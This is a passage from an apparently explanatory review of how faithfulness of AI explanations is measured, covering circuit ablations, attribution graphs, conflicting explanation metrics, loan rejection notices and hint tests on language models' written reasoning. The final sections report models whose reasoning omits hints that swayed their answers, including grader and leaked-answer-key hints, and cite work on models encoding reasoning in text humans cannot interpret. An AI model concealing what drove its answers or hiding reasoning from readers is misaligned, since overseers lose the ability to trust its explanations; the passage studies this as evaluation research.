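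The comparison is slightly less damning than it sounds, because the version that matched the trained autoencoders on interpretability could still turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees, enough to move it well towards a real feature. Their experiment on artificial data is more convincing because they built the activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and so could check how many each autoencoder found. All four types of autoencoder they tried reproduced 71% of the variation, but three found only 7–9% of the features and the best found 43%.

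### Switching off parts of a network

Some explanations name the parts of a network that produce an output. Changing those parts can settle questions that changing the input cannot. For example, a lender's program could compute a score as max(income, savings) directly, or as half of (income + savings + the gap between them). Both programs give every applicant the same score, so changing an application cannot show which program the lender uses. Only the second has a part that computes the gap, and for an applicant with an income of 1.5 and savings of 0.5, switching that part off lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.

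In a language model, researchers call such a set of parts and the connections between them a circuit. A much-studied example completes a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then gives something to someone, so that the missing last word should be "Mary". The usual measure of performance, m, is how much more strongly the model favours "Mary" than "John". To test a circuit, the evaluator ablates everything else, which means replacing its activations with values that carry no information about the answer. The usual score, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give it in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, is:

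faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every part ablated. For example, if m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 for the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8.

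The score shows whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but not whether the model has other ways of producing it. To test for those, the evaluator ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls the result completeness and treats 0 as ideal, because nothing outside a complete circuit should be able to produce the behaviour. (Liao and colleagues use the same term for how much an explanation covers.) A circuit should also be minimal, meaning that it contains no unnecessary parts. In the invented example, part C is a backup that works only when B is off, and D does nothing.

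| Circuit | m, circuit alone | Faithfulness | m, circuit ablated | Completeness (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3.3 | 0.8 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| A, B, C, D | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| Full model | 4.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first three circuits are equally faithful. Someone who kept pruning the circuit as long as its faithfulness did not fall would discard C along with D, and would then wrongly believe that switching off A and B disables the behaviour. Minimality matters because the full model is perfectly faithful and complete but explains nothing.

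Real networks have backups like C. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) looked for a circuit of up to 50 neurons for each of 16 prompts. Fifteen of the circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median size of 12 neurons. At 20 neurons, 14 circuits were that faithful, but ablating the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word at least fivefold for only 11. For some prompts, much of the probability remained because other pathways supported the same word. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

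### The choice of ablation

An evaluator can replace an activation with zero, with its average over many prompts (mean ablation), or with its value on another prompt, such as one with different names (resampling). In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed how much such choices affect the measured faithfulness of the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2, an early language model. The circuit's discoverers, using mean ablation, had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. With other reasonable choices, such as ablating connections instead of whole parts, or ablating at every word, the result could rise above 100% or fall below 0%. Even with the original method, results for individual prompts varied widely around the average.

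Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny network that others had built by hand to calculate the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which doesn't depend on the text. Whether this connection counts as part of the circuit depends on the method, because zero ablation destroys the position information and resampling leaves it intact. Three automatic search methods seemed to miss part of the correct circuit when it was defined using zero ablation, but recovered it perfectly when it was defined using resampling.

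Both keys are correct because the ablation partly defines the task. For the Mary-and-John sentences, the task under zero ablation covers both why the model produces a name and which name it produces. Under mean ablation, it covers only which name, since it is taken as given that a name comes next. A faithfulness score is therefore incomplete unless the kind of ablation is stated. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports results for several kinds side by side.

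### What the benchmarks have found

Mueller and colleagues standardised the test by fixing the replacement prompts and measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. One of their summary scores is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best, and a method does well only if its small circuits are faithful too. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, random circuits scored 0.75. One search method's circuits scored 0.29 when it used mean ablation and 0.03 when it used resampling.

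The benchmark uses resampling, so this gap partly reflects the search and the test using the same kind of ablation. The researchers also trained a small model with a known circuit, where the same method identified the right connections slightly better with mean ablation (0.78 out of 1) than with resampling (0.73). One small model isn't enough to establish which is better in general, but the result shows that the choice with the better benchmark score can be worse at recovering the true circuit.

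A slower method that tests every connection separately scored 0.02. The best later entry described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) scored the same, so there is little room left for improvement on this task. On a harder set of school science questions, which none of the teams attempted, the best existing method scored 0.18.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two equal-sized circuits gets the better score on a standard measure of faithfulness. They counted a circuit as better if, on new prompts, it more often gave the model's answer or, in one task, a valid answer. Among circuits that four search methods found in language models, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. Two other scores produced similar errors.

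Those figures are for resampling, and most of the mistakes were small. The higher-ranked circuit was on average only one or two percentage points worse, in a test with 100 prompts. The researchers' reference measure also came from circuits with everything else resampled, so it is a second ablation test and does not measure the intact model directly. Zero ablation performed much worse. On a task about comparing years, with circuits the researchers generated by randomly swapping connections in a published one, it misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the higher-ranked circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

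Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced signals, which make the rest of the model operate under conditions that don't normally occur. Greying out pixels causes the same problem in a model's input. By restoring some of the original signals, they were able to reverse the wrong preference in 96 of 100 misranked pairs. They searched up to 50 combinations of signals per pair but checked each repair on new prompts, so the result is good evidence that the unusual conditions contributed to the misrankings.

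### Attribution graphs and replacement models

An attribution graph traces how features lead to other features and finally to the output for a single prompt. Researchers usually draw it from a replacement model, which they make by swapping blocks of the original network for transcoders trained to imitate those blocks using sparse features. As *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes, the version for a single prompt also makes the computation linear and freezes attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. The graph therefore cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

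The imitation is imperfect, so researchers add error terms that make up the difference on that prompt. The output then matches by construction, so they judge the graph with two other measures. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that travels through features rather than error terms. Graph completeness is the share of influence on the graph's nodes that comes from features or input words. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model, in line with closed-source tools. At that replacement score, about a fifth of the influence still passes through error terms, which remain unexplained.

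A stricter test removes the error terms and compares the replacement model's outputs with the original's. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model had the same most likely next token as the original 98.7% of the time. Results are worse for some image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image. *DifFRACT* (2026) ran a similar test on an image generator, replacing 32 blocks at once and comparing the finished pictures.

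The replacement could agree with the original on every output and still work differently, as the two loan programs do. So someone who finds an important feature in the graph still has to change it in the original model and check that the output changes as expected from the graph.

### Testing what a part is said to do

A circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score even if the researchers who found it are wrong about what each part does, because the score depends only on which parts they kept. An evaluator can test their claims about the parts by swapping activations between inputs. Mueller and colleagues do this for the claim that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. They run the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, but insert the supposed "carry" activations from 30 + 47, which doesn't need one. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

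DAS uses the proposed algorithm to search for the matching activations. With this method, the prediction was correct in 65% of swaps at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, and in 35% for the smaller Gemma-2 2B. Predictions based on the claim that Llama first works out the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question were correct in 84% of swaps. A low percentage is hard to interpret, because the model may add in some other way, or the search may have missed the activations that hold the carry.

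## Why faithfulness measures disagree and how they are themselves tested

Different checks of the same explanation often give conflicting results. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, describe a model that classified a one-line film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Four explainers scored the words of the review. LIME's explanation ranked last on sufficiency but first on another metric, the fraction of words that an evaluator has to delete, in order of importance, before the model changes its decision. An explainer that deletes one word at a time ranked first on sufficiency and last on the other metric.

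*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi et al., 2023) found that metrics also disagree on tabular data, such as loan applications. Even a single metric can produce conflicting rankings. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that how explainers rank on deletion and insertion depends heavily on the baseline. Many people use metrics to choose between explainers, which often disagree about the same model, but conflicting metrics don't settle that choice.

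### Metrics that reverse each other's rankings

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. One case is enough, so the definition doesn't measure how often reversals happen. Their proof uses an invented model with four on/off features and a score of 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three attributions, and for sufficiency and comprehensiveness they treat each attribution's two highest-scoring features as the rationale.

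| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is best) | Sufficiency (low is best) | Comprehensiveness (high is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each metric. The top attribution predicts every single-feature change exactly, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of 1, while adding either of the other features raises it to at least 18. Features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other, much as income and savings do in the loan model, so removing one lowers the score only a little, but removing both lowers it by 19.

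To show where metrics differ, Shanklin and colleagues describe each one in three parts: which altered inputs it compares with the original, how it assesses the model's response to each comparison, and how it combines the assessments.

faithfulness = aggregate over comparisons of [assessment of the model's response]

Comprehensiveness assesses a single comparison, while infidelity averages its assessments over many. Eight metrics rebuilt from assessments like these fall into three groups. The first group requires attribution scores to match or track changes in the output. The second requires the output to change when the evaluator disturbs the features the explanation names. The third requires those features to support the output by themselves, or the output to stay the same when the evaluator disturbs everything else.

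Metrics in the same group can still differ. A metric called PGI adds noise to the most important features and increases with any change in the output, up or down, whereas comprehensiveness increases only when the output falls. Including a feature that holds the output down would therefore raise a rationale's PGI but lower its comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for the disagreement. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as people do about fairness. They might agree on what to measure and differ only in how accurately they measure it. Or they might share a general idea that leaves important choices open. Shanklin and colleagues favour the third, and call faithfulness a common but incompletely specified relation between a model and an explanation. Their main argument is that only a definite claim can be checked for accuracy, and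 neither a rationale nor an attribution comes with one. The rationale "income" could mean that the loan score depends on income, or that income is enough to support the score. For the typical applicant, whose savings can replace her income, the first claim is false but the second is mostly true.

This is convincing for the metrics they cover, but their framework only includes metrics that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. These metrics could not tell apart the two loan programs that reach identical scores by different calculations. No choice of comparisons will settle whether a faithful explanation has to match the internal calculation or only the outputs, because that is a dispute about what faithfulness is.

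### The assumptions behind the tests

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the faithfulness tests then in use. They do not endorse these assumptions, and the loan model violates all three.

| Assumption | Tests that rely on it | How the loan model breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | Checking that models with the same decisions get the same explanation, or that a surrogate's decisions match the model's | Two programs can give identical scores by different calculations |
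| Prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar | Checking that similar cases get similar explanations | Two nearly identical applicants get nearly the same score, one from income and the other from savings |
| Linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Deleting the parts that an explanation ranks highest or lowest | The effect of removing income depends on savings |

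The linearity assumption explains much of the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Suppose that feature contributions added up, and that a rationale contributed c out of a total of T. Removing the rationale would lower the model's output by c (its comprehensiveness), and keeping only the rationale would lower it by T − c (its sufficiency). The rationale with the highest comprehensiveness would then always have the lowest sufficiency score, which is the best one. The two metrics can only rank rationales in opposite orders when features interact.

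*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* proposes scoring groups of features as a remedy. This works on the loan model. If income and savings count as a single feature, "funds", removing funds lowers the model's output for the typical applicant by 0.6, and removing her credit history lowers it by 0.3. Keeping only funds lowers it by 0.3, and keeping only credit history lowers it by 0.6. Both metrics now rank funds first. However, the explanation no longer shows her whether her income or her savings mattered.

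Real models rarely satisfy the assumptions in full, so Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations graded by how faithful they are, not just labeled faithful or unfaithful. This is sensible, but it makes the choice of metric more important. A single counterexample can show that an explainer is not perfectly faithful, but grading it requires a metric, and the available metrics disagree even on how to rank explainers.

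### What a lender must tell a rejected applicant

If the choice of metric depends on what an explanation claims, the setting in which the explanation is used may help to determine that choice. Shanklin and colleagues test this idea on adverse action notices, the letters in which American lenders have been required since 1976 to state the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. Under official guidance, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. Lenders do not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use any particular method to choose the reasons. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

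Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that a letter can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Switch the factors from the reference's values to the applicant's, one at a time, in every possible order. Average each factor's effect on the predicted risk of default over all the orders.
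4. Name the factors with the largest averages, up to a fixed number.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure ranks notices of a given length exactly as a certain faithfulness metric would, although nobody presented it as one. The equivalent metric replaces various groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values, then correlates the fall in predicted risk with the share of the notice's reasons that were in the group. This equivalence makes it possible to examine the procedure's choices one by one.

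In lending, there are good reasons to choose a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. One method in the official guidance compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know where she fell short of that standard. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its worked example uses a much stronger profile that is at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

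The difference can change which reason a rejection letter gives. Suppose the loan model rejects an applicant with an income of 0.8, a credit history of 0.7 and savings too small to matter. Compared with someone who only just qualified, with an income of 1 and a credit history of 0.8, her income lowers her score by 0.12 points and her credit history lowers it by 0.03, so a letter with one reason gives income. Compared with a strong applicant, with an income of 1.1 and a credit history of 1.5, the reductions are 0.18 and 0.24, so the letter gives credit history.

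The setting leaves open what to do when factors act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's procedure credits each of the joint factors with 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either joint factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

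Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. Suppose a penalty applies when at least one of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Splitting joint effects between factors at least avoids counting the same effect twice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who does this still has to show how the resulting reasons help the applicant. They leave the procedure's assessment and aggregation for future work, so even in this well-documented setting, only part of one metric has been justified.

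### Reliability

Once an evaluator has decided what a metric should measure, she still needs to know whether it measures it well. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a method from psychology, where researchers check whether different raters reach the same result. They treated each image as a rater. If a metric is reliable, most images should put the explainers in a similar order. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement:

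alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues used one network, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with four explainers and an edge detector that ignores the network. They tested three metrics on 10,000 images. The first measured the average fall in the network's output as they replaced pixels from the most important to the least. The second did the same in the reverse order. The third correlated each pixel's score with the effect of replacing that pixel alone. The highest alpha was 0.48, which fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. The correlation metric's alpha never exceeded 0.18.

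The metrics also contradicted one another. When the researchers replaced the most important pixels first, the best explainer was either SHAP or the gradient multiplied by the input, depending on whether the replacements were random colours or the mean colour. When they replaced the least important pixels first, the edge detector was among the best and the gradient multiplied by the input came last. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, which an evaluator can replace without losing much information.

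A low alpha does not always mean the metric is flawed, because an explainer may be more faithful on some images than on others. The edge detector's success is stronger evidence against the metrics, since a method that ignores the model should not do well on a test of faithfulness to it. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general finding about these metrics. A reliable metric can also be consistently wrong, for instance by giving blurry heatmaps high scores on every image. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes raising alpha by changing how the model is trained, which is of little help to someone who has to explain a model already in use.

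Researchers still use these metrics despite the warnings. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores explainers by the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, and proposes optimising explanations directly for those areas.

### Comparison with random explanations

Chan and colleagues tried to measure whether metrics are right as well as consistent. They define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

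diagnosticity = P(metric ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Nobody knows for certain which of two real explanations is more faithful, so the study paired explanations from real explainers with random scores, which are almost certainly less faithful. It generated 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and model, using three text datasets and two models (BERT and a simpler convolutional network).

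| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of importance with output as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with output as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of words deleted before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
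| Whether deleting the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The score in the bottom row is far below chance mostly because of ties. Deleting one word rarely changes a decision, so both explanations usually get the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they do well and need few runs.

However, distinguishing an explanation from random scores is an easy test for a metric. Evaluators usually have to choose between two serious explainers, and a metric that can distinguish LIME from noise may be unable to distinguish it from a slightly better explainer. The result also does not solve the original problem, because the two recommended metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) nevertheless uses diagnosticity to evaluate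 its own new versions of both metrics.

A wrong explanation that is not random can be harder to catch. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes an absurdly incorrect attribution called Fake-CAM that outscored leading explainers on existing metrics. Metrics can also be circular. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) objects that many of them measure how closely an explainer resembles the metric, which evaluators then treat as the truth. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one such metric, which checks whether the attribution scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Explainers designed to satisfy that equation pass automatically.

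### Models with a known basis for their decisions

A stronger test uses a model whose reasons the researchers already know. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used decision trees, which reach an output by checking one feature after another. They trained one tree on images of simple shapes against a black background and another on similar images with textured backgrounds, where blacking out pixels creates more unnatural inputs. Each dataset had 52,000 images. For every test image, they read the explanation from the tree's path and weighted each pixel by how much checking it had helped sort the training data.

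They argue that this explanation is perfect, so a sound metric must give it a perfect score. None of the four metrics they tested did, and the best was 30% off. They conclude that current metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The model certainly followed the tree's path, but the weights do not show how much the output would change if a pixel changed, which is what infidelity measures. Even for the loan model, whose formula is known exactly, no single explanation gets a perfect infidelity score for both small and large steps. A poor score for a true explanation may mean that the metric is faulty or that it tests a different claim.

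Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid this difficulty by comparing two explanations of the same kind. They edit two copies of a language model so that both give the same answer for different reasons. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should answer no, one because it treats her as a researcher and the other as a lawyer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy but not the second, and a good metric should score it as more faithful to the first. They usually make the edit by putting the false fact in the prompt.

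One study tested seven metrics for written explanations on four tasks, using two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. No metric scored above 0.50, the score for guessing, on every task with both models. The most dependable metric, which paraphrases the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, was significantly better than guessing in 5 of the 8 combinations of task and model. The metric that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.824 on fact-checking with one model and 0.280 with the other. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, no metric was significantly better than guessing. Using larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently improve the scores.

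Some of the lowest figures are again due to ties. The dots metric scored 0.008 on fact-checking when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when it recorded how far the model's confidence moved. It is also uncertain whether the edits always planted the intended reasons. An edited model should assign a higher probability to an explanation that fits its edit than to one that doesn't, but on the analogy task it did so for fewer than half of the pairs. One metric's score of 0.939 on that task is therefore hard to interpret. The fact-checking edits worked much better, so the large gap between the two models on fact-checking is stronger evidence against the dots metric.

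Newer work plants the known answer in other places, such as the input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) inserts a sentiment word into a sentence, so the researchers know what changed and in which direction the output should move. They check the output measure first, because a measure that misses the inserted word cannot support any claim about faithfulness. Then they find which of the language model's internal features became more or less active, and score each attribution by how well it separates these features from distractors, where 0.5 is chance. Finally, they ablate each feature to see how much of the word's effect it carried.

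*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares metrics with people's judgements of whether a model's written reasoning is unfaithful, and reports that the metrics fail where the model's answers are wrong. Human labels are a weaker standard than a planted reason because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people cannot see how the model reasoned. The benchmark's documentation and data were also inconsistent about what the four label codes meant, so the researchers had to work out the meanings themselves.

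Researchers can also test metrics against one another without knowing the right answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) samples several pieces of reasoning for each question, ranks them by one metric, trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones, and scores it on the other metrics. If all the metrics measured one property, training on one should improve scores on the others. Sun, whose thesis includes this work, reports that it does not do so consistently, even among closely related metrics.

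### Abandoning the metrics, picking a winner or arguing from the use

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recommend against using current faithfulness metrics in real decisions until better ones exist. This is reasonable for a metric that does no better than guessing when the correct answer is known, as several did in Zaman and Srivastava's tests. But it is too strict as a general rule, because without metrics people would have to judge explanations by how convincing they look.

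Validation can rule out some metrics, such as those that produce mostly ties or give an edge detector a high score. Chan and colleagues expect it to show which metrics to adopt as well, but it cannot settle the choice between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because they measure different things. Sun notes that even planted reasons define faithfulness only relative to a particular task and intervention. She advises against looking for one universal score and would prefer standards that state what each metric measures and where it fails.

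Shanklin and colleagues are right that the intended use has to be settled before choosing a metric. In Subhash and colleagues' example, a loan applicant needs an explanation with no false entries, because she will act on each entry, while a scientist looking for protein interactions may accept some false entries if the explanation misses nothing. The two need different metrics, and no experiment on the metrics alone could show that.

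Justifying a metric by how the explanation will be used does not replace validation, since a metric can address the right claim and still measure it badly. It also leaves room for abuse, because a lender could try several reference profiles, pick the one that produces the least embarrassing reasons, and then find a purpose to justify it. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the choices with their justification. This would be a better safeguard if lenders also had to make the choices before seeing the resulting reasons.

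## Faithfulness of explanations that language models write

A lender that uses a language model to assess loan applications can ask the model why it refused someone, without needing a separate explainer. The model will write a clear paragraph about the applicant's income and credit history, but that explanation may have little to do with what produced the refusal.

A language model writes an explanation as it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that this process has no access to information about how the model reached its earlier answer. The model has the question, the answer and what it learned from many texts in which people justify similar answers, which is enough to make a good case for almost any decision. Developers also train models to be coherent and helpful, which makes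 their explanations more convincing but not necessarily more accurate.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a short story. Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model has to choose whether Jordan wants to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose the model chooses "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the story says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. Only that word changed, so it caused the switch. An explanation of the new answer that leaves out the secrecy is unfaithful, even if its other reasons are sensible.

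Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer, because the text becomes part of the model's input. Researchers therefore test both whether the text mentions what influenced the answer and whether the answer depends on the text. Reasoning can fail the first test and pass the second. For example, a hint may steer the reasoning towards a particular answer without being mentioned, while the answer depends entirely on that reasoning.

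### Hint tests

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced hint tests in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure, and found that the cues shifted the models' answers although the written reasoning did not mention them. Chen, Benton and colleagues used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The test has four steps:

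1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of these have written reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

hint faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 questions, the hint changes 200 answers, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those cases. The score is 50 / 200 = 25%. Chen and colleagues found scores of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

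The score ignores the 800 answers that the hint did not change. A model that mentioned every hint, whether or not it mattered, would score 100%. Cheah and colleagues therefore use a measure called Phi-CCT, which is the correlation, over all the questions, between whether the hint changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Two invented models show the difference:

| Model | Mentions among the 200 changed answers | Mentions among the 800 unchanged answers | Hint faithfulness | Correlation |
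|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 25% | 0.28 |
| B | 50 | 200 | 25% | 0 |

Model B mentions the hint a quarter of the time whether or not the hint had any effect, so readers can't tell from its explanations when the hint mattered. Model A's mentions are much more informative, although both models have the same hint faithfulness.

### Results for twelve models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the hint test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights and between 7 and 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions on academic subjects without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Five of the hints were text, and these changed 10,276 answers. The sixth moved the wrong answer to the top of the list.

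Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", counted as acknowledgment, and a panel of three other models judged the remaining cases.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
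|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
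| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Both methods assessed the same texts, but the professor hint has the highest rate under one and the second-lowest under the other. Young did not compare either method's results with human labels. The single judge's question seems closer to measuring faithfulness. The hint changed the answer in these cases, so reasoning that mentions the professor only to dismiss his opinion is misleading, but it would still pass the phrase search.

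According to the single judge, the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the newer study used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for the judge, and that the model may have changed between the studies. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

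Models may also acknowledge harmful hints more often than helpful ones. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so the rates Young reports may overstate how often models acknowledge correct hints.

A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one answer, which left little reason to discuss the hint in the final text. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

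### Changing the written reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes first. They cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed.

Suppose a language model has to apply the loan formula to an applicant with an income of 1.2, savings of 0.4 and a credit history of 1. It writes: "The larger of income and savings is 1.2. 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The score is 1.02."

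| Test | What the evaluator does | Expected result if the answer depends on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Keeps only the first sentence and asks for the score immediately | The model often gets the score wrong |
| Corruption | Changes the first sentence to "The larger is 0.4" and lets the model continue | The model answers 0.54 |
| Paraphrase | Rewords every step but keeps the meaning | The model still answers 1.02 |

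The paraphrase test checks for information hidden in the wording of a model's reasoning steps. If rewording the steps changes the answer, the model was relying on something other than their meaning. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning steps in text in ways human readers cannot interpret.

Lanham and colleagues found that Claude models depended on their written reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. On most tasks, larger models depended on it less, perhaps because they can solve easy problems without writing anything down.

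An answer that stays the same is only weak evidence of unfaithfulness. The model might have calculated the score internally using the steps it wrote down, in which case the text is redundant but accurate. It might also have corrected the planted mistake, as a careful reader would. An answer that changes is equally inconclusive, because it shows that the text influenced the answer but not that the text included every factor that did.

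### Asking for an edit that would flip the answer

A counterfactual self-explanation is a claim that a small change to the input would have led to a different answer. An evaluator can easily check it by making the change and asking the model again.

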